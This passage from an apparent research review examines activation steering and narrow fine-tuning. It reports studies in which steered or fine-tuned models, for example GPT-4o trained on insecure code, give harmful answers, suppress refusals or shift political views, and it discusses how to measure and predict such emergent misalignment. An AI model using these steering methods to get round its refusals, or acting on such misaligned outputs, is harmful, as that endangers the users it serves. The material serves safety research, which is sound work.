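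Cao and colleagues decline to call the pattern a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change in behaviour at some critical strength. They tested only five strengths, on one model with one set of layers, which is too few to locate such a point. The jump from 8.6% to 37.4% between α = 2 and α = 2.5 also doesn't require a critical point, because it is roughly what a steady rise in log-odds would produce. The log-odds of a misaligned response rose by 3.4 between α = 1 and α = 2, and by 1.8 between α = 2 and α = 2.5, or 3.7 per unit of α. However, the α = 1 figure rests on a single misaligned response.

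The later fall needs no change in the model's readiness to comply. The misalignment rate is a product:

misaligned share of all = coherent share × misaligned share of coherent

At α = 3, the product is 20.1% × 63.5% = 12.8%. If one factor rises and the other falls smoothly with steering strength, their product can have a sharp peak.

### All responses or only coherent ones

Dividing the number of harmful answers by all responses estimates how often a person who sends such requests would receive a usable harmful answer. That rate is about a third as high at α = 3 as at α = 2.5. Dividing by coherent responses instead estimates how often the model's answers are harmful when they are coherent, and at α = 3 most of them were.

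The share among coherent responses can also mislead, because it leaves out responses that strong steering made incoherent. At α = 3, 250 prompts produced no coherent response. The 63.5% share underestimates the model's readiness to comply if short refusals stay coherent more often than long harmful answers, and overestimates it if refusals become incoherent more often. The figure also doesn't show whether misalignment was still increasing. The rate among coherent responses rose from α = 2.5 to α = 3 only if at least 185 responses were coherent at α = 2.5.

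At α = 5, the misaligned share of coherent responses is nearly meaningless because only four responses were coherent. None of the four was misaligned, but a true rate as high as 50% would not be surprising. Reporting only that "0% of coherent responses were misaligned" would hide the collapse in coherence, so either rate has to be reported with the number of coherent responses.

### Vectors from a single example

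A vector can have broad effects even when it is optimised on a single example. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes an earlier experiment on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which produced its vectors by optimisation rather than by taking differences between activations. The procedure adjusted each vector until the model gave a suitably high probability to one piece of harmful code in response to one programming request. The experiment used four such vectors, each for a different piece of code, together with another vector that suppressed refusals.

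The steered model then answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, and it gave harmful answers much more often than the unsteered model did. The refusal-suppressing vector alone had a far smaller effect. These questions did not ask for anything harmful, so the experiment fills part of the gap left by the StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI results.

The four vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.37. These are far higher than random directions would give, but low enough to show that broad misalignment does not depend on one exact direction.

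The evaluation discarded refusals and responses that scored below 50 for coherence. Removing refusals makes the remaining answers look worse on average than the model's full output, so these results can't be compared directly with the rates on StrongREJECT. However, counts of harmful words in unfiltered responses changed in the same direction, so filtering is unlikely to have created the effect.

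Stronger steering changed the kind of misalignment. With one vector and one question, moderate strengths mostly produced generally harmful views, while high strengths produced code and talk of hacking, the subject of the vector's single training example. One explanation, which the post calls extremely speculative, is that the model combines weak steering with the question, so only the vector's general meaning has an effect, while strong steering replaces the question. That replacement would be an early stage of the limit in which the output no longer depends on the prompt. Because the kind of misalignment changes, a count of generally harmful answers could fall before the text breaks down, as the blackmail rate did under strong anger.

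### Angle and norm

Adding a vector to an activation changes both the activation's direction and its norm, which is its length. If the activation has norm r, the steering direction s has length 1, and c is the cosine of the angle between them, then h + αs has

new norm = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new cosine with s = (rc + α) / new norm

The table shows what this means for an activation that starts at a right angle to the steering direction (c = 0).

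| Push, as a multiple of r | New norm, as a multiple of r | Cosine with steering direction | Cosine with original activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.001 | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

A push of 0.05, as in the blackmail test, turns such an activation by about three degrees and hardly lengthens it. Larger pushes turn and lengthen it more. Later layers normalise the activation before using it, so its original information about the prompt shrinks by the same factor as the activation grew. With a push three times as long as the activation, that information enters the next layer at about a third of its usual size.

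*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) studies changes in angle and norm separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It first trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Rescaling every activation to norm 1 barely changed the classifiers' accuracy. For sentiment in film reviews, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 92.5% to 92.4%. A classifier given only the norm was right 53.4% of the time, close to guessing. The information about these concepts was therefore almost entirely in the angle.

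They then steered with a formula that sets angle and norm independently:

h′ = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) · u)

Here u is the part of the original activation at a right angle to s, scaled to length 1. γ is the cosine between the steered activation and the steering direction, and β multiplies the norm. Setting β = 1 gives "spherical steering", which rotates the activation without changing its norm. Some researchers had recommended this method for that reason.

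Keeping the norm fixed was harmful at γ = 0.7, the strongest setting. Raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores for the intended behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Since 1.2 was the highest value tested, the best norm may be higher still. Ordinary addition, with α chosen for each token to reach γ = 0.7, would lengthen an activation that starts at a right angle to the steering direction by a factor of 1.4. This method also kept perplexity lower and MMLU scores higher than spherical steering did.

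Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity, leaving room for information besides the concept. But β lengthens every part of the activation equally and the next layer normalises it, so that layer reads the same input whatever β is. A more likely reason is that each later layer adds an output of limited size, which changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. If these layers respond badly to an unusual input, a longer activation would limit the damage.

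Broken text depends on how steering is spread over tokens as well as on the norm. When Aparin and Gaintseva used one fixed α for all tokens, restoring the original norm afterwards made little difference to perplexity. At high strengths, turning every token by the same angle was much more damaging than adding the same vector to every token, even when both methods preserved the norm and reached the same average cosine.

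In a further test, they kept γ and the norm fixed but turned the rest of the activation in another direction. Perplexity rose, most of all when the turn was towards directions in which activations normally vary a lot. This supports the view that text gets worse when steering displaces information about the context that the model needs.

These results come from steering at a single layer, three quarters of the way through each model. The perplexity figures are for Wikipedia passages, so they measure how much steering harms prediction in general, but not whether the steered model's own answers are readable.

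### Pushing only as far as a target

A fixed vector pushes every token equally, including tokens that already show the desired trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares this with two methods that adjust the push to each token. Both measure the activation's position ρ along the steering direction and leave it alone if it lies above a threshold m, which a classifier sets between examples with and without the trait. Below the threshold, they add the following amounts along the steering direction:

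target method: s − ρ

mirror method: 2α(m − ρ)

The target method moves the activation to a chosen position s. The mirror method moves it across the threshold in proportion to how far below the threshold it started, and α = 1 gives an exact reflection. Neither method limits the shift in output probabilities, which the KL budget of Azizi and colleagues is meant to do. They cap the push only in the sense that its size depends on the activation's starting position and it ends at a set position.

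The experiments instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. A judge model gave each response separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

| Trait | Method | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No steering | 24 | 94 | 82% |
| Honesty | Fixed push | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Honesty | Target | 77 | 87 | 66% |
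| Honesty | Mirror | 62 | 89 | 79% |
| Compassion | No steering | 25 | 88 | 82% |
| Compassion | Fixed push | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Compassion | Target | 75 | 91 | 78% |
| Compassion | Mirror | 71 | 95 | 82% |

With normal instructions and no steering, coherence was 95 in the honesty test and 94 in the compassion test. Steering towards honesty therefore lowered coherence by 6 to 8 points, depending on the method. Steering towards compassion lowered it by 7 points with the fixed push and 3 with the target method, but did not lower it with the mirror method. In Qwen3.6-27B, the three methods differed by at most one point on either trait.

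The similar coherence scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the settings. For each method, they took the strength and layer with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, so the table could not show a large loss. The methods differed more outside these settings. At high strengths, the fixed push towards compassion increased the average response length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024, which suggests that many responses were cut off.

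Differences between the methods also built up over a conversation, which a test of single responses would have missed. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed push. It rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method.

Steering towards a target can still require a large push. For honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations above the average position of honest responses. Single tokens vary more than response averages, so the target was less unusual than that figure suggests, but it was still well outside the normal range. The honesty threshold was also too high for Llama. Ordinary text often fell below it, so the target method pushed tokens that needed no correction, which explains why MMLU accuracy fell even further than with the fixed push. In Qwen,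 the same method lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Readable text that fails to answer

Coherence scores can stay high even when steering makes a model much less useful. In a third test, Llama-3.3-70B was told to be abusive and steered away from toxicity. With a fixed push at α = 3, its responses scored 85 for lack of toxicity and 90.5 for coherence, close to normal. But on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. The two results were measured at slightly different layers, so the scores don't describe exactly the same steered model. With the target and mirror methods, the preference rate stayed between 44% and 53%.

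A strongly steered model can still write readable text. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly gave the public access to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had fixed an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value. The model wrote fluent sentences but kept bringing up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. Most of these answers would pass a check for repetition or bad grammar. A judge that also considers relevance, as in the insecure-code experiments, might give them low scores, but a low score would not distinguish a model fixated on one subject from one that can no longer form sentences.

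## Steering and fine-tuning along a single value

Golden Gate Claude showed that setting one feature to a very high value can make it dominate a model's answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes weaker steering of the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using features related to social bias and politics. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that a separately trained network identifies, and researchers label it based on the texts that activate it.

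### Feature steering and social bias

Anthropic tested 29 features at steering factors from −20 to 20. For every feature, accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. Yet raising the steering factor from −5 to 5 for a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance increased the share of anti-abortion choices on multiple-choice questions by 50 percentage points.

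The same feature raised anti-immigration choices by 21.6 points, while the feature for immigration itself raised them by only 3.9. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature's label describes the texts in which it is active, and Anthropic points out that this need not match what the feature causes. A "multiple perspectives" feature worked more as its label suggests, lowering bias scores in all nine categories tested.

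The range from −5 to 5 limits damage to general knowledge. It doesn't measure how extreme the political answers were, because multiple-choice answers show which side the model took but not how strongly.

### Trade-offs between pairs of values

A model's commitment to a value is easier to measure when that value conflicts with another. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote requests that set two values against each other without naming either. In one, a user asks for a withdrawal letter to cash out a retirement account early and buy a food truck, which sets the user's wellbeing against their autonomy. A judge model scored how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100. The margin is the difference between the two scores and runs from −100 to 100.

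To find a direction for each pair, Che and Wu compared several responses to the same request and estimated how the activations changed as the margin rose. They then clamped the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 12:

h → h + (α − u · h)u, with α = f × typical length of h

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and u · h is the activation's current position along it. Clamping replaces that position with α, so every token's activation ends up at the same position along u. At f = 0.30, an activation of typical length that starts at a right angle to u turns by about 17 degrees.

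The swing is the average margin at f = +0.30 minus the average margin at f = −0.30. Across ten pairs it averaged 52.5 points out of a possible 200. The table shows six of the pairs. Its last column adds the swing to the starting margin, which would be the margin at f = +0.30 if the negative push had no effect. The actual margin at f = +0.30 can be higher than this only if the negative push raised the margin instead of lowering it.

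| Pair | Margin without steering | Swing | Upper limit at +0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy over autonomy | −71.5 | 85.7 | 14.2 |
| Wellbeing over autonomy | −71.6 | 78.0 | 6.4 |
| Harmlessness over helpfulness | 2.9 | 71.3 | 74.2 |
| Honesty over helpfulness | −49.8 | 41.6 | −8.2 |
| Fairness over helpfulness | −43.0 | 18.0 | −25.0 |
| Honesty over wellbeing | −11.0 | 14.9 | 3.9 |

The largest shift was for privacy, where the model went from strongly favouring autonomy to favouring the two values about equally. Steering towards honesty or fairness left it favouring helpfulness on average. Of the ten pairs, only the three that set harmlessness, compliance or non-manipulation against helpfulness could have ended up with helpfulness far behind. These are averages, so a margin near zero could also come from a mixture of responses that strongly favour one value or the other.

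Stronger steering moved the margin further but made the text less coherent. Average coherence was 91 without steering and about 84 at f = +0.30, compared with 88 for random directions. For harmlessness against autonomy, it fell to 68. The margin still moved further with stronger steering when Che and Wu kept only responses scoring at least 85 for coherence, so incoherent text does not explain the trend. The dose-response experiment tested no strengths between 0 and 0.30, so it cannot show whether commitment builds up gradually or jumps.

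### How specific a value direction is

Che and Wu also applied each pair's direction to the other nine pairs, giving 90 combinations. In 86% of these, the direction still produced a swing of more than 10 points towards the value that the researchers' written principles put first. A single direction shared by all the pairs did as well as the ten separate ones, with an average swing of 52.1 points compared with 50.4.

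A direction labelled "privacy over autonomy" therefore largely represents something more general. Nine of the ten pairs set a protective value, such as privacy or harmlessness, against helpfulness or autonomy, so the common element is probably a choice between protecting someone and doing what the user asks. This element is not simply refusal, because removing a refusal direction from the activations left most of their predictive power for which value a response would favour, although this test did not involve steering.

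Ten points is a low threshold on a 200-point scale, especially with about 40 responses at each setting. Random directions produced an average swing of only 3.2 points, but individual ones sometimes caused large changes, and the paper does not report what share of them would have met the same threshold. All the steering results come from one layer of one model.

The shared direction is much less informative when two protective values conflict. Che and Wu used the original ten pairs to predict how honesty and privacy would be ordered along it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the prediction had the wrong sign in 88% of repeated samples of the data. Someone steering with a direction built this way could push the model towards the value they meant to weaken.

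### Compatible and opposed values

Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values gives a more detailed prediction about spill-over. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering vectors follow this arrangement, using 20 values.

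They steered towards each value in turn and measured how often the model chose an answer expressing each of the other 19 values over a neutral one, which gives 380 effects. They subtracted the vector's average effect on all values and the average effect of all vectors on the measured value from each effect. They then weighted the remainder by cos(18° × k), where k is the number of steps between the two values on the circle. The weight is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites, so the total is high when steering towards a value increases the choice of neighbouring values more than opposite ones.

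Vectors built from differences between activations, including difference-of-means vectors, followed the predicted pattern. Vectors optimised to produce the desired answers did not. Both kinds promoted their target value about equally well, so testing only that value would not have revealed the difference.

The result does not establish that steering suppresses opposed values. If steering towards benevolence raises the choice of universalist answers by 8 points and of power-seeking answers by 2, and its average effect is 5, then the effects after subtracting the average are +3 and −3. Power-seeking counts as suppressed even though the model chooses it more often. Because the alternative answer was always neutral, a vector could also raise every value by making the model more likely to express values at all. Subtracting the average would remove a general effect like the one Che and Wu found.

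The match with the theory was also moderate. In the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between difference-of-means vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with those the circle predicts. The correlation was 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use.

### Targets that a push does not reach

Steering hardly shifts some values. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of 32 values. They steered mainly through prompts because changing activations gave them only limited control.

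A judge model scored each response by ranking it against five reference texts of known intensity, and repeated this with three sets of texts. The rankings gave an intensity from −10 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly supportive). Ranking was more reliable than asking judges for a number. Different models disagreed about whether the same text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases when they rated it directly, compared with 29% when they ranked it.

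The response to steering depended on the value, the direction and the model:

- Conformity barely moved in either direction.
- Hedonism rose when the prompt asked for more of it but resisted attempts to lower it.
- Security already scored high, so it had little room to rise and mostly moved down.
- Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their usual level of benevolence even when told to reject it strongly, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way in both directions.

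Steering two values at once could move one of them in the wrong direction. When Kim and colleagues told models to strongly reject two opposed values, one often fell sharply while the other fell only a little or even rose slightly. When they set different target intensities for five values, the one with the strongest positive target dominated, and the negative targets mostly weakened their values without reversing them.

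Scores on this scale cannot exceed 10, and a response more extreme than every reference text scores at or just beyond the edge of their range. Kim and colleagues can therefore show that a model failed to reach a target, but a model that went far past the strongest reference text would score about the same as one that only matched it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A push can also succeed in changing behaviour and still make a model worse at its task. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied readiness to act, such as whether a model calls a software tool or answers without one. They separate two quantities using signal-detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a model tells apart situations that call for action from those that do not. The criterion is how much evidence it needs before it acts. If H is the share of cases in which it acts when it should, and F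 the share in which it acts when it should not, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. A positive c means the model is biased towards not acting. Braun's d′ measures the same kind of separation, but between activations instead of decisions.

The table shows three models with the same sensitivity, d′ = 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on cases that call for action and the accuracy on cases that do not.

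| Criterion c | Acts when it should | Acts when it should not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (reluctant) | 31% | 7% | 62% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| −1 (eager) | 93% | 69% | 62% |

Lowering the criterion by 1 raises the reluctant model's accuracy by 7 percentage points and reduces the middle model's by 7. Lowering it by 2 makes the reluctant model behave like the eager one. It then has the same accuracy as before, but acts in 81% of cases instead of 19% (if the two kinds of case are equally common). An evaluation that reports only accuracy would show no effect.

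Dong and colleagues built steering vectors from models' own "Yes" and "No" answers to questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Steering five models towards acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers instead used 50 labelled examples to choose the sign and strength of steering for each benchmark, accuracy fell in only one combination. The fixed steering lowered accuracy mainly because many models did not need it.

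They also fine-tuned four models to keep the change without steering. Each model learned to imitate a steered copy of itself, by minimising the KL divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and its own at the point where it answers:

loss = Σ_questions KL(steered copy‖model in training)

The training target is thus a particular shift in the output distribution, measured at a single token. Training on 940 questions made the models more ready to act when tested on six other benchmarks, in all 23 combinations that Dong and colleagues scored. Sensitivity stayed almost the same on the five benchmarks where they could measure it from the answer probabilities.

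Part of this was only a stronger preference for the word "Yes". When the researchers reworded the original questions so that "No" meant acting, most of the shift changed sign. They therefore trained further copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to imitate a teacher whose only change was a higher logit for "Yes", and compared the results on two benchmarks that have no yes-or-no answers. In both models, imitating the steered copy increased readiness to act more than imitating the "Yes"-biased teacher did, so something broader than a word preference had carried over. But in Qwen3-8B, the preference for "Yes" alone produced half to three quarters of the effect, so training a model to give one short answer more often can evidently make it readier to act in other formats too.

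### Political answers and the shape of the curve

Political stance is a useful test of spill-over because questionnaires already exist for it. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered three models with emotion vectors and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that ranks political parties by how well they match a person's answers to policy statements. In Mistral-7B, positive emotions moved individual answers to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right. The party ranking stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions, so the shifts were too small or too scattered to change it.

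The other two models hardly responded. Qwen-2.5-7B stuck to one answer on 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B on 95%. The probabilities of those answers may still have shifted, so a stronger intervention might change many answers at once.

Hollbeck and colleagues argue that safety audits should report the direction of an effect and the shape of the dose-response curve, not just the size of the effect at one strength. For example, three vectors could each shift a political score by 10 points at α = 1, but the first one's effect might still be rising steadily, the second's might have levelled off at α = 0.5, and the third's might have peaked at 20 points and be falling. Doubling the strength would then have a different result for each vector, which a comparison at α = 1 would not show.

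Prompts can also produce large effects in the opposite direction to the one intended. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models political labels and then a political compass test. The label "right-authoritarian" moved every model in the intended direction, but "left-libertarian" moved three of the smaller ones to the right on economics. For Qwen2.5-7B, this mistaken shift was about twice as large in standardised terms as the correct shift under the other label, so size alone would not show which label had worked. One possible reason for the mistaken shift is that "libertarian" usually refers to free-market views in American English.

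A reversal could also occur if a model's internal political scale covers only a limited range, so that pushing beyond it has less effect or the opposite effect. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) proposes this as a prediction for others to test. Economic and social positions moved together across its 13 prompt conditions, but the paper does not claim to have identified the mechanism.

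### Fine-tuning on one-sided data

The clearest reports of extreme political answers come from fine-tuning. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on right-leaning or left-leaning answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were defensible, written in dry academic prose, and passed OpenAI's moderation. The trained models shifted in the same political direction as their training data on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. Training on 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did.

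Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. The prompt reproduced most of the political shift on new economics questions, but usually much less of it on other subjects. The size of the shift on the training subject was therefore a poor guide to the shift elsewhere. The comparison isn't quite even, because the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples, four times each.

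The test for extreme content used 85 prompts that probed hard-right views and 85 that probed hard-left ones. A judge scored each response from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. Training on right-leaning economics raised the average score from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left prompts. A move to the right cannot explain the second increase. Many of the prompts pressed for extreme content, and training may have made the model more likely to go along with them, whatever their politics.

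Eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" avoid this problem. The original model never gave an extreme answer to them, but the model trained on right-leaning economics did in 28% of samples, and one trained to express conservative tastes in music did in 51%. These models solved mathematics problems about as well as before, so a general breakdown is unlikely.

This is the best evidence that pushing a model along one value can produce extreme and coherent answers, but it rests on eight questions and one judge's standard for what is extreme. In one published example, the right-leaning model attributed racial disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences. This answer is far from the original model's, but it makes a contested claim about causes and does not call for harm. Average effects were smaller and varied between models. On a separate opinion survey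 that needs no judge, a partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. In Gemma-3-12B, the average shift across subjects was about a fifth as large as in GPT-4.1 for the right-leaning data and half as large for the left-leaning data.

Extreme answers can also appear without any consistent change in values. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but their political ratings were similar and had no clear partisan direction. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, whereas the original model almost always answered 9.

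When Terry asked the models to explain such ratings, some replies defended them, while others were incoherent or contradicted them. In one, the model wrote that the answer should have been a 9. The original model had put at least 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions, and training spread that probability out. If a model that always answered 9 began choosing evenly among the ten digits, it would answer 0 or 1 a fifth of the time without moving towards any position. Extreme ratings are much better evidence of a change in values when related questions shift in the same direction, as they did for Graham and colleagues but not for Terry.

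## Narrow fine-tuning, probability shifts and emergent misalignment

Training on 200 economics answers was enough to change the views a model expressed on crime and the environment. Emergent misalignment is a harmful form of this spread from narrow training to unrelated topics. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. When given prompts unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers have since produced the effect in many model families with other narrow data, such as incorrect advice, and steering can produce it too.

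Researchers usually detect emergent misalignment by sampling and judging thousands of a model's answers. Measuring the probabilities that the model assigns to a few fixed texts would take much less computation, but it would work as a substitute only if those probabilities predicted what the model writes.

### A preference shift in three models

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) measured both in the same models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on bad advice about extreme sports. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

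For the probability measure, they paired each test prompt with one aligned and one misaligned response. They first computed the average log-probability per token that a model M gives to a response y after a prompt x:

q_M(y | x) = (1/number of tokens) · Σ_t ln P_M(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y)

The model's preference for misalignment is the difference between the two responses, and the preference shift ΔS is how much fine-tuning changed it:

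S_M = q_M(misaligned) − q_M(aligned)

ΔS = S_M − S_original

A positive ΔS means fine-tuning made the misaligned response more probable relative to the aligned one. For the behavioural measure, each model wrote eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside its training subject. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
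|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ΔS, 50 discovery pairs | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Mean ΔS, 10 validation pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned answers in free text | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |

In all three models, the shift was positive, as expected, for nine of the ten validation pairs and at least 49 of the 50 discovery pairs. All three also often gave misaligned answers.

ΔS does not rank the three models reliably. The finance model comes first in every row, but the medical model is ahead of the sports model on the discovery pairs, level with it on the validation pairs and behind it in free text. The free-text gap between medical and sports is only 7 answers out of 1,344, which chance could easily produce, so the mismatch isn't evidence against ΔS. The agreement about finance is weak evidence for ΔS, because a useless measure would put the right model first one time in three. Even a perfect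 ranking of three models would occur by chance one time in six.

Differences in ΔS also do not match differences in misalignment rate well. The finance model gave misaligned answers 29% more often than the medical model, but its ΔS was only 5% higher on the discovery pairs and 2% higher on the validation pairs. The amount of training does not predict misalignment any better. The medical model had the lowest misalignment rate even though it was trained for 397 updates and the others for 337.

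One reason to expect a loose connection is that ΔS compares only two texts. If both responses are 100 tokens long, a shift of 0.29 per token multiplies the odds of one against the other by e^29, or about four trillion. But the model could write an enormous number of other texts, and ΔS does not measure the total probability of all the misaligned ones. In addition, the medical model wrote both responses in every pair, so the pairs may suit it better than the other two models.

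### A larger range of shifts

The three models may be too similar for ΔS to separate them. Another of Haseeb and Tahir's experiments covers a wider range. In each fine-tuned model, they chose five of the attention heads that did most to move the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three of the five were the same in all three models. When they replaced the chosen heads' output with the original model's, misaligned answers became much rarer.

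The table combines two measurements on the same nine prompts. The misalignment rates come from replacing all five heads in each model, but the preferences come from replacing only the three shared heads, so the two "replaced" columns describe different interventions.

| Model | S, fine-tuned | S, heads replaced | Misaligned, fine-tuned | Misaligned, heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | −0.066 | 38.9% | 22.9% |
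| Finance | 0.013 | −0.107 | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Sports | −0.022 | −0.122 | 41.7% | 11.1% |

The original model's preference on these prompts is the same in every comparison, so ranking by S gives the same order as ranking by ΔS. Across the six settings, S and the misalignment rate have a rank correlation of 0.94. The only pair out of order is again the fine-tuned medical and sports models. The finance model had the largest fall in both preference and misaligned answers, and the medical model had the smallest fall in both.

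This suggests that the preference shift can distinguish large changes in misalignment but not small ones. The evidence is still thin, because the six settings come from three related models and the preference varied far more between prompts than between models. In the medical model, it ranged from −0.33 to 0.62.

The result also depends on which heads were replaced. Haseeb and Tahir compared each set with ten random sets containing the same number of heads in each layer. Replacing the random sets left the average rate at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, so replacing five randomly chosen heads would not have had the same effect. Coherence did not fall when they replaced the chosen heads.

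### Activations as an earlier signal

Researchers can use activations to predict a model's behaviour before it writes anything. They build a direction for a trait, as they would a steering vector, then measure how far fine-tuning moves the activations along it. Chen and colleagues (2025) call such a direction a persona vector when it represents a character trait.

Haseeb and Tahir built a direction of this kind for each model from its activations on the misaligned and aligned responses. At the last token of the prompt in layer 23, fine-tuning increased the cosine similarity with that direction by 0.076 for medical, 0.087 for finance and 0.073 for sports. The gap was largest at this layer for two of the models and almost the largest for the third. The activation shifts put the models in the same order as ΔS on the discovery pairs, so they succeed with finance and have trouble with the other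 two, as ΔS does. This doesn't independently confirm the ΔS result, because the directions come from the same pairs.

Activations can also help predict which questions will get misaligned answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. On questions left out of the fit, the predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variance between questions. How the model represents a question before fine-tuning therefore matters a good deal, but the predictions left at least half of the variation unexplained.

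### From behaviour in training to behaviour elsewhere

The behaviour that training directly teaches is a better-tested predictor than either probabilities or activations. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on sycophantic answers. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the length of training and other settings, then compared the rate of the behaviour on the training subject with its rate on other subjects. The two rates followed a nearly straight line once they had converted both to positions on the standard bell curve with the function z:

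z(rate elsewhere) ≈ a + b · z(rate on the training subject)

For each pair of subjects, different models and training settings mostly fell along the same line. Training for less time or at a lower learning rate moved a model down that line, so these changes reduced the spread to other subjects mainly by teaching the model less.

The stricter test fits the line without one model, then uses it to predict that model's results. These predictions accounted for a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Individual models could depart from the line. After training on extreme sports, for example, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 on medical questions, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

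Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern using training loss, which falls as a model fits its training data better. In most cases, misalignment on other subjects rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. On one dataset, they tried several learning-rate schedules to see whether any would fit the data equally well with less misalignment, but found no substantial difference.

Changing which layers are trained can change this link. Mukherjee and colleagues found a slope of 0.63 for do-it-yourself questions when they trained only the first three layers on bad medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If both lines had an intercept of −1, a value invented for illustration, the rate of unsafe advice on do-it-yourself questions would rise from 16% to 62% with the first slope, and from 16% to 41% with the second, as the rate of unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to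 98%. Training late layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects they tested for unsafe advice. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour was about as common on other subjects as on the training subject.

Two models can therefore show the same change on the training subject but differ in how far it spreads. The line also has to come from earlier models whose behaviour on both subjects is known, so it can't be the first warning of an unfamiliar kind of misalignment.

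In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of a change in one trait predicts the size of changes in others. They pushed three models towards 24 traits, one at a time, using system prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A judge scored every trait after each push. To compare traits, they converted the scores to log-odds and divided by each trait's spread.

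In 237 successful runs, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait. Larger changes in the target trait tended to come with larger changes in the others, but there were many exceptions (rank correlation 0.45).

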